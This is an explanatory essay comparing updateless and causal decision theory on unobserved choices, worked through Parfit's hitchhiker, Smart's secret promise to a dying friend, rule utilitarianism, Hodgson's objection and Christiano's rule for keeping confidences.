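# Updateless and causal decision theory when no one will ever observe the choice

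## What the two theories say, and when a choice counts as unobserved

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it cannot be sure what its options will lead to. Causal decision theory (CDT), which philosophers worked out in the late 1970s and early 1980s, judges an act by its effects. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 on the web forum LessWrong, evaluates policies, which are rules that assign an act to every observation the agent might make. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before any evidence came in, even after it has made an observation.

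Updateless decision theory (UDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) recommend the same act in most choices. They differ only where something the agent values depends on the choice in some way other than through the act's effects. Choices that nobody will ever observe are a good place to look for such cases, because reputation and fear of punishment play no part in them, but the absence of witnesses does not by itself create that kind of dependence. Suppose a selfish causal agent has promised something to a stranger and knows that nobody will ever find out whether it keeps the promise. It seems to have no reason left to do so. An updateless agent might seem to have one, since most people, looking ahead, would rather be the sort who keep promises, but that preference alone is not enough for UDT to recommend keeping this one.

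### The vocabulary and the causal formula

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying and not studying are the acts. A state is a way the rest of the world might be, and an act and a state together determine an outcome. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome, whether the agent's reasons are selfish or not. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

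Passing depends on studying, so the student is wrong to treat "will pass" and "won't pass" as the states and conclude that not studying is better because it is more fun in either. Suppose the student assigns a utility of 1 to passing without fun, −8 to failing without fun, 5 to passing with fun and −2 to failing with fun. If the chance of passing is 90% with study and 20% without, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6.

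So the states must be independent of the acts, and the older dispute in decision theory is about which kind of independence is required. Evidential decision theory (EDT) requires that the acts carry no information about the states, which amounts to choosing the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. CDT requires that the acts have no causal influence on the states. In both theories, the probability of an outcome depends on the option chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that CDT takes this dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential.

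Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, began from what a sensible person does with a major decision, which is to ask of each act what would happen if she performed it. Their rule, as Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, sets it out, gives an act a the value

EU(a) = Σ over outcomes o of P(if a were done, o would result) · u(o)

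where P is the agent's probability and u the utility. The rule needs there to be a fact, for each act, about which outcome would follow, and chance can take that away. Gallow imagines someone charging $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false, both get probability zero, and the formula gives this dreadful bet a value of zero, no worse than declining it.

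David Lewis avoided the trouble in a 1981 article, *Causal Decision Theory*. He complained there that decision theory in its best-known form had steered clear of the thought that the best act is the one the agent believes will most tend to cause good results. His formula is

EU(a) = Σ over k of P(k) · u(a and k)

Each k is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does. Gallow shows that the two formulas give the same number when every act has a definite outcome, and they agree in all the cases that matter here. Lewis's version holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence by using the same P(k) for every act, since no act can influence which k is true.

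The prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before it learns which situation it is in. Updating replaces the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. The agent sets the probability of each possibility that the observation rules out to zero and scales up the other probabilities so that they sum to one. A causal agent updates before it applies the formula, so its P(k) is P(k | x), where x is everything the agent has seen. An assessment made with the prior, before the agent observes x, is called *ex ante*.

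### The updateless formula

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm. The algorithm receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The world is a program, or one of many possible programs, that runs the algorithm somewhere inside it. If the algorithm returns Y, every program that runs it on X receives Y, and so does every program that runs a differently written but logically equivalent algorithm on X. Dai counted all of this as consequences of the choice, whether or not any physical cause connects the places where the algorithms run.

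A tidier statement comes from McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*. Let E be a complete history of how all the programs run, let U(E) be its utility, and let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that E would be the history if the algorithm returned Y on input X. The 2009 rule is to pick the Y that maximises

EU(Y, given input X) = Σ over E of M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

The algorithm never uses X to discard histories. It chooses an output for input X, but the sum still includes histories in which X never arrives. Dai pointed out that this is often harmless, because a program adds the same amount to every option if it never feeds the algorithm X and its course does not depend on the output in any other way. The algorithm can then ignore the program without setting its probability to zero.

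In February 2010 Dai published a correction, under the title *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*. The trouble it fixes shows up in a game for two copies of one agent. One copy sees a 1, the other sees a 2, each must say A or B, and both win only if their answers differ. Under the 2009 rule the copy that sees a 1 compares A with B while treating its own answer to a 2 as something to guess at. Nothing in the comparison favours either letter, the other copy is in the same position, and they may well both say A. The corrected version, UDT1.1, evaluates whole input-output mappings f:

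EU(f) = Σ over E of M(f, E) · U(E)

The agent finds the best mapping f\* and, on receiving X, returns f\*(X). The mapping "A on 1, B on 2" is certain to win, and both copies choose the same mapping because they run the same search with the same tie-break. A mapping from inputs to outputs is a policy, so from here on UDT means choosing the policy with the highest expected utility on the prior, then doing what it prescribes for what one has observed.

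Both versions leave M unspecified. Dai called it a "mathematical intuition" and listed reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. Searching through every policy is also infeasible in practice. An agent with two acts to choose from after ten yes-or-no observations has 1,024 possible inputs, and so 2^1,024 policies. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, a later LessWrong post on attempts to make the theory a usable algorithm, describes the running time as double-exponential. Neither problem matters much here, because each case has few policies and stipulates what depends on what.

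Functional decision theory (FDT) is closely related to updateless decision theory. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) have the agent ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results wherever that procedure is run. They use the term "subjunctive dependence", or more plainly logical dependence, for the relation between the procedure's output and everything that would differ if the output differed. For example, two calculators that add the same numbers show the same sum, though neither affects the other. An agent and a good model of it are related in a similar way.

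### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard first example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride into the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce this afterwards but is very good at detecting lies. Yudkowsky and Soares measure utility in dollars, value survival at $1,000,000, and put the driver's accuracy at 99%.

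Write V for the value of survival, c for the payment and r for the driver's accuracy, and count death as zero. The driver takes a passenger who will in fact pay with probability r, and a passenger who will in fact refuse with probability 1 − r. A policy of paying on arrival is then worth r(V − c), and a policy of refusing (1 − r)V. Paying is better ex ante when

r(V − c) > (1 − r)V, that is, when r > V / (2V − c)

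With these figures the threshold is 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 0.50025. The driver has to be only a hair better than a coin.

| Driver's accuracy | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 499,500 | 500,000 |
| 0.51 | 509,490 | 490,000 |
| 0.99 | 989,010 | 10,000 |

The prior probability of ending up in such a desert doesn't affect the comparison, even if it is one in a million, because it scales both columns by the same factor.

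Once the passenger reaches the city, the causal agent updates on having arrived. Paying then leads to V − c and refusing leads to V, since paying can't change the fact that the passenger was rescued. So the causal agent refuses. It can foresee this while still in the desert, so it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver most likely leaves it there. EDT also recommends refusing, because given that the passenger is already safe, paying indicates only that it will be $1,000 poorer. The updateless agent also knows it is in the city, but it uses that fact only to look up what its policy prescribes there, which is to pay.

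Because survival is worth so much more than the payment, ordinary human skill at telling whether someone means to pay would do. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, which casts the psychologist Paul Ekman as the driver reading the passenger's face, notes that a fairly good reader is enough if the passenger values the improved odds of survival at more than $1,000. Suppose a mediocre face-reader would rescue refusers half the time. Paying is the better policy if payers have a 50.1% chance of rescue, since 0.501 × $999,000 is slightly more than the refusers' expected $500,000.

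Yudkowsky and Soares also observe that the hitchhiker problem has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem. An agent sees two open boxes, one holding $1,000 and the other $1,000,000, and may take both. A predictor filled the second box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it full. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give expected winnings of $990,010 for an agent who would leave the $1,000 and $11,000 for one who would take both. Each figure is exactly $1,000 above its counterpart in the last row of the table, because the agent can still take the $1,000 when the second box is empty, while a dead hitchhiker has nothing. Many people feel that the hitchhiker should pay but that the agent should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to framing, and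 partly to the feeling that it is wrong to cheat someone who has saved your life. If they are right, people approve of UDT's answer to the hitchhiker problem partly for reasons that have little to do with decision theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the arithmetic shows that paying is rational. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act in advance, then it is rational to behave predictably as though one had, and that people who behave this way get more of what they want. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, denied the general principle behind that step. He described a man who, when an armed robber threatens his children, takes a drug that makes him briefly mad and therefore impossible to coerce. Parfit held that taking the drug is rational but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. The point also applies to sane people. Parfit's Kate is a writer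 who is better off for caring more about her books than about her own comfort, and she voluntarily works herself to exhaustion, which she believes is irrational on her own theory of self-interest. A causal theorist can likewise say that in the desert case it would be good to be a payer but it is still a mistake to pay. Both positions accept the figures in the table, so the figures do not decide between them. The two sides disagree about whether to assess the policy or the act.

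### A driver who never finds out

In the case so far, the driver sees whether the passenger pays. Suppose instead that the driver asks for the $1,000 to go into a charity's collection box in the city, drops the passenger at the roadside and leaves the country for good. The box already holds cash from hundreds of people, and nobody keeps a record of donations. The passenger's choice is then unobserved in the full sense, meaning that no one else will ever see it, learn of it or infer it from its traces.

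For a passenger who does not care about the charity, the calculation is the same as before, because r is the accuracy of the forecast the driver made in the desert, and the formula does not include anything the driver learns later. The updateless passenger puts the money in the box whenever r is above 0.50025. The causal passenger keeps it, and the causal case for keeping it is clearer than in the original story, where a cheated driver might have made trouble. A choice can be unobserved and still predicted, because the forecast is made before the act and is not a trace of it.

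UDT's advice to pay depends on how accurately the driver predicts the passenger's choice, not on the value of honesty. If the driver cannot read faces at all, so that r is exactly one half, refusing is worth 500 more than paying, and the updateless passenger promises to pay, rides and keeps the money. The passenger's choice changes with the accuracy of the forecast, even though the promise and the debt of gratitude are the same and the choice is still unobserved.

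Suppose the passenger cares about the charity and values its getting the money at b. In the city, paying is worth V − c + b, so the causal passenger pays whenever b exceeds c. Ex ante, the policy of paying is worth r(V − c + b). With b at 600, the causal passenger refuses, and the updateless one pays if r is above about 0.5001. With b at 1,200, the causal passenger pays regardless of the driver's skill. Now suppose the driver tends to strand passengers who would pay, with r at 0.4. Paying is worth 400,080 ex ante and refusing 600,000, so the updateless passenger refuses, and the charity doesn't get the money that the causal passenger would have given. UDT's departures from CDT follow from how the rescue depends on the policy, and they sometimes lead to less decent conduct.

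Discussions of unseen choices tend to conflate several kinds of case, which a walker alone in the mountains could meet in one day. In a hut, she counts the knots in a floorboard, from the left or from the right. The order affects nothing she values, so both options have the same expected utility and either is rational under both theories. The case would be different if somebody had staked something on a forecast of how she counts. Then she eats the last of her own chocolate, which benefits her, affects nobody else, and is rational under both theories. On the way down, she finds a loose stone above the path. If she leaves it, it may fall on someone weeks later, and nobody will ever connect the accident with her.

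People most often confuse "nobody will know" with "it makes no difference" in the stone case. CDT counts an untraceable injury in full as an effect of leaving the stone, weighted by how much the walker cares about strangers. If she cares a good deal, CDT recommends moving the stone, whether or not anyone sees her. If she does not care at all, CDT gives her no reason to move it, and UDT does not add the missing concern, because it uses the same utilities. The collection box case is of the same kind for any passenger with b above zero.

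### Why the theories usually agree

The claim that UDT adds nothing in ordinary cases can be proved in a few lines. Let w range over possible worlds, where each world specifies everything that the agent's act cannot influence. In w the agent observes x(w) and makes one choice. Write π for a policy, so that the agent in w performs π(x(w)). In full generality, utility in a world could depend on any part of the policy, including what it prescribes for observations the agent never makes there:

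EU(π) = Σ over w of P(w) · U(w, π)

Now assume that the policy matters in each world only through the causal effects of the act performed there. Then U(w, π) is just u(w, π(x(w))), the utility that this act would bring about in w, and P(w) is the same for every policy. Grouping the worlds by what the agent observes in them gives

EU(π) = Σ over x of P(x) · [ Σ over worlds w with observation x of P(w | x) · u(w, π(x)) ]

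Each observation x has its own term, which contains the policy only at x, so maximising each bracket separately maximises the whole. The bracket is Lewis's formula, applied after updating on x, with the worlds as his dependency hypotheses. When the factor P(x) in front is positive, it does not affect which act is best. The best policy therefore consists of the best act at each observation, and an updateless agent and a causal agent with the same prior and utilities do the same thing (ties aside). If P(x) is zero, the term vanishes and the policy may prescribe anything at x. This leaves a gap in the equivalence, though a causal agent cannot update on such an observation in the usual way either.

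The walker and her stone satisfy the assumption. Suppose she has a 0.3 probability of finding fresh footprints, which would show that the path is in use, and otherwise finds none. If she leaves the stone in place, it has a 10% chance of hurting someone if there are footprints and a 0.1% chance if there are none. She values an injury at −1,000 and the effort of moving the stone at −5, and moving it removes the danger. Leaving it therefore has an expected value of −100 with footprints and −1 without, while moving it is worth −5 either way. A causal agent moves it only if she finds footprints. An updateless agent compares policies as evaluated before she looks at the path: "move it if there are footprints" is worth −2.2, "always move it" −5, "never move it" −30.7 and "move it only if there are none" −33.5. She chooses the first, which is also the causal agent's policy. Neither calculation includes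 a term for whether anyone is watching.

Dai's original article gives an example of this. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and the algorithm must state the probability of red before each draw, earning a logarithmic score for accuracy. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, which is one half at first, then four ninths if the first ball was red, and so on. An agent who updates would give the same numbers. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* also grants that standard decision theory works well where an agent influences the world only through what it actually does.

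Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT, CDT and EDT agree in settings where events correlate with the agent's act if and only if the act causes them. CDT and FDT can agree even when this condition fails, because a correlation alone does not make them differ. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion produces both a love of smoking and cancer, so smoking is evidence of cancer without causing it. Under EDT, the agent should not smoke. Under CDT and FDT, the agent should, since the lesion does not depend on the agent's decision procedure. UDT is harder to place. Dai's formula resembles EDT's, but MacDermott and colleagues read its notion of dependence as logical, which puts UDT with FDT here. The proof above avoids the question by assuming that utility depends on the policy only through the act's effects.

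That assumption can fail in four ways, and every disagreement between the two theories in the cases below involves at least one of them. One way is through a predictor. In the hitchhiker case, a passenger who dies in the desert never reaches a cash machine or pays, but the probability of that outcome depends on what the policy prescribes for the city. The sum no longer splits, because the policy's instruction for the city affects a term in which the agent never sees the city.

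The condition also fails if a payoff in another outcome of chance depends on what the agent would choose in this one. For example, someone might reward the agent if a coin lands heads, based on what the agent would do if it landed tails. The agent's policy then affects what happens in both cases, even though its act after tails has no effect on what happens after heads.

If the same decision procedure runs in two places, a policy fixes what happens in both, but the act in one place has no causal influence on the other. MacDermott and colleagues separate updatelessness from logical dependence by describing an updateless form of CDT, which evaluates policies by their physical effects without conditioning on observations. Like UDT, it leaves the $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb problem. But it defects against an exact twin in a prisoner's dilemma, because changing one's own policy does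 not physically change the twin's. To cooperate, the agent must also count what depends logically on its choice.

The last is an inability to tell situations apart. This makes the splitting fail only when the same observation comes up more than once within a single world. For example, a forgetful driver may pass two identical junctions on one journey and be unable to tell which one this is. Whatever the policy prescribes for "I am at a junction" happens at both, but the causal agent, choosing at one, takes what it does at the other as given. Uncertainty about which of two possible worlds is the actual one causes no difficulty, because the bracket already averages over worlds that look the same.

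## A secret promise to someone who has since died

Utilitarians, who judge conduct by its consequences for everyone's welfare, debated secret promises long before anyone compared causal with updateless decision theory. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) imagines that a friend dying on a desert island makes him promise to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. When Smart gets home, he controls the money. A hospital could do more good with it, and nobody else knows about the promise.

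Smart concluded that he ought to give the money to the hospital. As an extreme utilitarian, now usually called an act utilitarian, he judged each act by its own consequences and treated "keep your promises" as a rule of thumb. The rule is usually a good one because a broken promise weakens people's faith in promising, but a breach that nobody hears of can't do that. Smart admitted two remaining drawbacks. Breaking the promise would slightly weaken his habit of keeping promises, and he would have to lie, which he disliked doing, whenever somebody asked what the dying man had wanted. He was fairly sure that in practice he would keep the promise, but he thought this reflected his habits rather than what he ought to do. He also thought that if a note washed ashore in a bottle and revealed what he had done, other people would be rational to condemn him, even though he had acted rationally. Here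 he followed the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who distinguished the usefulness of an act from the usefulness of praising or blaming it.

Smart told the story again in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). In this version, the fortune was a hoard of gold and the hospital needed an X-ray machine. Smart asked whether anyone could say he had done wrong without seeming heartless.

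Critics of utilitarianism prefer versions with less at stake. As Liberman (2020) recounts in *Consequentialism and Promises*, W. D. Ross described a man who promises a dying friend to pass the friend's property to a third person, who knows nothing about the promise. A fourth person would make better use of the property. Ross held that honest people do not settle such a case by asking who would benefit most, because they recognise a duty to keep promises that is separate from the duty to do good. In *Little-known objections to utilitarianism*, Edward summarises another version, which came from Roderick Firth and was modified slightly by Jan Narveson in 1963. You and Jones are marooned on an island, where Jones starts growing flowers. He falls ill and asks you to look after them when he is dead, and you promise, although flowers don't interest you. Tending them will make nobody happier, so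 an act utilitarian must say that doing so has no moral value, but most people feel that it has some.

These cases are awkward for act utilitarians, who usually hold that a promise binds because it raises expectations that it would be bad to disappoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) lists the island case among those where no expectation survives, since the person who held it is dead. Some utilitarians accept the result. Narveson thought most people would not bother to keep a promise once it was clear that the other party no longer cared.

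CDT's recommendation depends on what the survivor values. It recommends the hospital to a survivor who weighs everyone's welfare equally, and keeping the gold to a selfish one. It may recommend paying the jockey club to a survivor who values keeping promises for its own sake, or who wants the dead man's wishes carried out. Liberman describes a dispute over whether a consequentialist can treat promise-keeping as good in itself. Philip Pettit suggested that one could. Peter Railton objected that promise-keeping is good only as a display of moral qualities such as loyalty, so a theory that uses it to explain what is morally right no longer explains morality in non-moral terms. We can compare CDT and UDT without settling that dispute. Since both work from the same utilities, the comparison is clearest with a survivor who cares about welfare and attaches no further value to promises.

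### "What if everyone did that?"

People usually reproach someone who breaks a promise by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Smart took from the philosopher A. K. Stout a distinction between causal and hypothetical forms of this reproach. The causal form is a warning that other people will probably copy the act, making its full consequences worse than they look. The hypothetical form concerns only what would happen if everyone acted that way, whether or not anyone will. Smart's example of the hypothetical form is a man who thinks it wrong not to vote because the results would be bad if everyone stayed at home. He would still think so if shown proof that his own abstention would have no effect on other voters.

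Smart accepted only the causal form, and he pointed out that it doesn't apply when a promise is secret. CDT gives the same answer without a separate principle. If breaking a promise would lead ten other people to break theirs, the harm from those ten breaches is an effect of the act and counts toward the act's expected utility. Secrecy reduces the number from ten to zero. The hypothetical form plays no part in the calculation, because what everyone would do in an imaginary world is not an effect of what the survivor does.

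UDT differs from the hypothetical form, although both evaluate a general rule before considering the particular act. An updateless agent's policy is a rule for that agent. Other people's conduct varies with the policy only if something connects the two, and nothing in Smart's story does.

Smart allowed one argument that resembles the hypothetical form. In an example of Stout's, an edict forbids people to water their gardens in a drought. Smart imagined secretly watering a secluded bed and giving the flowers anonymously to a home for old ladies. He thought this might be right in a society where most people obey. But he concluded that among people who all reason as he does, nobody would water, because "what is rational for him will be rational for others". In Smart and Williams he revised this answer, arguing that the best result is for a few people to water, so each should give himself a very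 small probability of doing it, by throwing dice if necessary. Both versions depend on what other people will actually do and need many people facing the same choice, whereas the island case has only one survivor and one promise.

### What the dying man's trust depended on

The UDT analysis starts before the promise. The man asks, his companion promises, and the man either believes the promise or doesn't. He dies, and a ship rescues the companion, who then chooses what to do with the money. This choice can't affect anything that happened on the island. But the man's belief may have brought him peace of mind or led him to cooperate, and it may have depended on what his companion was going to do.

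Let p be the probability that the man believes a companion who will keep the promise, and q the probability that he believes one who will break it. Let t be the value to the companion of the man's dying reassured, and g the amount of extra good, as the companion sees it, that breaking the promise does. Suppose also that the man nods politely either way, so that the companion never learns whether he was convinced. Taking the value of an unreassured death and a kept promise as zero, the two policies are worth

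keep: p · t

break: q · t + g

Keeping the promise is the better policy when (p − q) · t > g. A causal agent that has already come home treats the man's state of mind as settled, so it leaves t out of the comparison and breaks the promise whenever g is positive. The updateless agent still weighs (p − q) · t against g, and keeps the promise when the first is larger.

In the example of Jones's flowers, suppose the survivor values Jones's peace of mind at 10 and avoiding the trouble of watering at 2, so g is 2.

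| What Jones is like | p | q | Keep | Break | UDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads his companion well | 0.90 | 0.20 | 9 | 4 | tending the flowers |
| Reads him badly | 0.90 | 0.75 | 9 | 9.5 | neglecting them |
| Would believe anyone | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9 | 11 | neglecting them |
| Would believe no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | neglecting them |

UDT's recommendation depends on how closely Jones's trust tracked the survivor's policy, just as it depends on the driver's forecast in the hitchhiker case. It also depends on the survivor's utilities. If the survivor never cared whether Jones died in peace, t is zero, and UDT recommends neglecting the flowers even if Jones could read him perfectly.

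UDT's recommendation in Smart's own case differs from its recommendation in the flowers case. Since p − q cannot exceed 1, UDT recommends keeping the promise only if t is greater than g, which means that the dying man's comfort must outweigh the extra good the hospital would do with the money compared with the jockey club. If the X-ray machine would save several lives, it almost certainly doesn't. An updateless survivor with Smart's values therefore gives the gold to the hospital, as Smart did, however good the dying man was at reading faces.

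The result can change if the man's trust produced something more than comfort. Suppose he has buried the gold and will reveal the place only to someone he believes. The gold would do 10 units of good at the jockey club, 100 at the hospital and none in the ground. If he believes someone who would keep the promise with probability p, and someone who would break it with probability q, then, ignoring comfort, keeping is worth 10p and breaking is worth 100q. With p at 0.95 and q at 0.05, keeping is worth 9.5 and breaking is worth 5. The updateless utilitarian therefore gives the gold to the jockey club, knowing that the hospital would do ten times as much good with it. The causal utilitarian would give it to the hospital, but is much less likely to have the gold. If q were 0.10, breaking would be worth 10, and the updateless agent would choose the hospital too.

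Smart's survivor seems to have promised in good faith, since he decides on the hospital only after his rescue, so even a dying man who was good at spotting lies would not have caught one. If the dying man can detect only what his companion intends at the time, he cannot tell someone who will later honestly change their mind from someone who won't, and p and q are nearly equal. UDT recommends keeping the promise only if his belief tracks what the companion will do after the rescue. Having known the companion for a long time might make that possible. It is easier if the companion has already worked out its own policy, because then, like the causal hitchhiker, it cannot honestly promise what it will not do, and skill at detecting lies is enough.

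A general trust that people keep their promises is not a reason under UDT to keep this one. Liberman reports Páll Árdal's suggestion that there are utilitarian reasons to keep deathbed promises, because people die happier if they know that others generally keep them. That may well be true, but a man whose comfort comes from what other people do would have been just as reassured by a companion who was going to break the promise. So p equals q, and UDT recommends breaking it.

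### Rule utilitarianism and general acceptance

Rule utilitarianism can support keeping the promise even to a man who would have believed anyone. It judges acts by whether they follow certain rules, and judges those rules by the good that would result if people adopted them. Smart called it restricted utilitarianism and associated it with the hypothetical form of "what if everyone did that?". In a 1955 article, John Rawls gave a version for promises that uses utilitarianism to justify the practice of promising as a whole. Under this practice, someone who has promised may not argue that breaking the promise would do more good, and this restriction is part of the practice's purpose.

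Liberman concentrates on a more recent version by Brad Hooker. On Hooker's view, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code of rules that would have the greatest expected value, with some priority for the worst off, if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalised it. Hooker thinks this code would require people to keep promises that benefit nobody. If it excused them from useless promises, people would too easily persuade themselves that their own promises were useless, and nobody could rely on a promise. An exception for secret promises to the dead would undermine trust in a similar way. Even if each breach stayed secret, the exception itself would be common knowledge, so every dying person would know that it applied to them.

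Rule utilitarianism and UDT both assess a general way of acting before looking at the particular case, but they compare different things. Hooker's theory assesses a rule by what would happen in a world where nearly everyone had internalised it, and the survivor's choice does not bring that world about. UDT assesses a policy by what would be different in the survivor's own world if this survivor had a different one. When Jones would have trusted anyone, very little would be different, so UDT permits the survivor to let the flowers die, while Hooker's rule requires watering them. In the buried gold case, UDT could be the stricter of the two. Hooker's rule has exceptions for more important obligations, which might include saving the hospital's patients, while UDT recommends giving the gold to the jockey club because the man would otherwise probably have kept its location to himself.

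Smart's main complaint against rule utilitarians was that they worship rules. If a sailor's almanac were right 99% of the time, but he had made a reliable calculation that contradicted it, it would be absurd to steer by the almanac. An updateless agent can defend keeping the promise in a way that the sailor cannot defend following the almanac. The ship's position does not depend on whether the sailor trusts his almanac, but the dying person revealed the buried gold because the survivor was the kind of person who keeps promises. A causal theorist will still send gold already in hand to the hospital, because causal theory assesses the act and not the policy. Where the dying person's trust did not depend on the survivor's policy, UDT abandons the rule as readily as Smart does.

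Smart and Williams also discuss David Lyons's argument that rule utilitarianism collapses into act utilitarianism. If breaking a rule in some circumstances does the most good, a better rule would make an exception for them, and so on until the rule permits whatever an act utilitarian would do. Hooker can resist this argument because complicated rules are hard for people to internalise. Liberman thinks this defence may prove too much. Promisers who can't be trusted to judge whether a promise is useless also can't be trusted to judge whether they have a good excuse for breaking it, so the same reasoning might rule out excuses that everyone accepts. UDT avoids this problem because it doesn't involve teaching people a general code, but it also offers no general protection to people who rely on promises.

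### Could perfect utilitarians promise each other anything?

In 1967 D. H. Hodgson argued that act utilitarianism undermines promising even among people who apply it perfectly. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* lays out the argument. A promise is useful because the recipient expects the promiser to keep it. A perfect act utilitarian will keep it only if doing so has the best consequences, which generally requires that the recipient expects it to be kept. The recipient knows this, and so has reason to expect it only if the promiser already believes that the recipient does. Neither belief can form without the other, so nobody has grounds to rely on a promise, and a society of perfect act utilitarians loses something very valuable by its own standard. The handout notes that this would not obviously make act utilitarianism false, and might only mean that people should not always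 live by it.

An act utilitarian has more trouble making a credible promise on the island than in ordinary life. Ordinarily, if the other person somehow comes to expect that the promise will be kept, the act utilitarian has a reason to keep it, because breaking it would disappoint that person. The dying man will not be alive to be disappointed. If he knows that his companion is a perfect act utilitarian, he can predict that the money will go wherever it does the most good, whatever the companion says. He can rely on the promise only if he asks for something the companion would have done anyway.

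Peter Singer replied to Hodgson in 1972. He argued that there is only one way to tell the truth but many ways to say something false, so a true statement is more likely to guide the hearer well, even if the hearer is as likely as not to disbelieve it. He treated a promise as a true report of a firm intention, which would make promising as reliable as truth-telling. The handout objects that some questions, such as whether there is a late train on Mondays, have only two answers. It also doubts that a report of what someone now thinks best is as useful as a promise, since they may change their mind. Singer also argued that promising is a valuable practice and that people have a reason to support it by keeping their promises. Hodgson had already considered such steps, and held that anyone who forms a habit of keeping promises even when act utilitarianism requires breaking them has partly given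 up the theory.

Liberman thinks that the replies by Singer and Narveson greatly weakened Hodgson's argument, and that a useful convention can give people the expectations they need. She adds that the convention does not give an act utilitarian a reason to keep a particular promise when breaking it would do more good. Singer's appeal to the practice is especially weak for the survivor on the island, because a breach that nobody hears of can damage the practice only through the survivor's own habits.

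Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, looked mainly at Hodgson's parallel argument about punishment and found that it rests on an unstated assumption that act utilitarians' behaviour has no effect on how others expect them to behave. Without that assumption, act utilitarians can build trust by their conduct. Regan thought it harder to see how they could convince distrustful people with ordinary moral views that they keep their word. A good record would do little to reassure a dying man about a secret promise. Act utilitarians have strong reasons to keep promises that others can check, so keeping even a hundred of those is little evidence that they would keep one that nobody can check.

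Updateless utilitarians can escape Hodgson's circle if they can work out each other's policies. The promiser compares policies before treating anyone's expectation as fixed, and a policy of keeping the promise makes the other person expect it to be kept. With perfect insight, p is 1 and q is 0, so they can credibly promise to tend each other's flowers whenever the reassurance outweighs the effort of watering. They could not credibly promise money to a jockey club if a hospital's need for the money far outweighed the comfort the promise would bring.

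Christiano (2013), in *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism*, proposed a moral theory with a similar structure. Under this theory, people should do whatever it would be best for the theory to recommend. Someone deciding whether to betray a friend's confidence reasons that the friend would not have trusted them if the theory recommended betrayal, so the theory recommends being trustworthy. On this argument, the theory is not self-defeating, because any other recommendation would by definition have worse consequences. The theory judges a recommendation by what would actually follow from it, including what other people can infer from it, whereas Hooker's version of rule utilitarianism judges a rule by what would happen if nearly everyone adopted it. A dying man who knows that his companion follows Christiano's theory could work out what it recommends without being able to read faces.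 If he has never heard of the theory and would have trusted anyone, its recommendation makes no difference to his trust, and it recommends that the survivor give the money to the hospital.

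## Keeping a confidence when discovery is very unlikely

The survivor on the island knew that nobody would ever hear of a broken promise. Someone thinking of breaking a confidence is usually less certain, because the friend who trusted them is alive, knows them well and might find out. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano (2016) proposed a rule for such choices. He picks the option whose consequences he would like best if choosing it made everyone aware that he is the kind of person who chooses it.

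Suppose Alice tells Bob in confidence that she is about to leave her job. Bob knows a colleague who would like the post and would benefit from time to prepare, and Alice would almost certainly never find out if he passed the news on. Under Christiano's rule, Bob has to weigh what would have been lost if Alice had known he would do this. She would probably not have told him, and Christiano thinks this loss is usually bigger than anything sharing could gain. Even though Alice did tell him, Christiano thinks Bob should consider how bad it would have been if she had kept quiet, and decide as though he did not yet know whether she would confide in him, which makes his assessment *ex ante*, like UDT's.

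Let s be the value to Bob of Alice's confiding in him, and g the extra good that passing the secret on would do, after subtracting any harm to Alice that Bob cares about. Let p be the probability that she confides in a Bob who will keep the secret, and q the probability that she confides in a Bob who will share it. Leaving discovery aside for the moment, the two policies are worth

keep: p · s

share: q · (s + g)

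Hearing Alice's secret is worth s to Bob, and passing it on is worth a further g. The probability that she tells him is p if he would keep the secret and q if he would share it. Christiano's rule in effect sets p to 1 and q to 0, so Bob keeps any secret that was worth hearing and that Alice would not have told a known gossip. UDT uses the real probabilities. With s at 10 and g at 2, it recommends keeping the secret if p is more than 1.2 times q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.7, keeping is worth 9 and sharing 8.4. If q is 0.8 instead, sharing is worth 9.6, so UDT recommends sharing. Under causal decision theory, Bob ignores s because he has already heard the secret, and weighs g only against what might happen if Alice found out.

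The rule permits some conduct that stricter codes forbid. Bob can tell the colleague if Alice would not have minded. In a comment under the essay, Christiano applied the same test to unkind remarks about an absent person, which he thinks are acceptable if that person would be fine with knowing that he says such things. He would also probably lie if declining to answer a question would give the secret away. A commenter suggested also refusing to answer some harmless questions, so that nobody could learn anything from a refusal.

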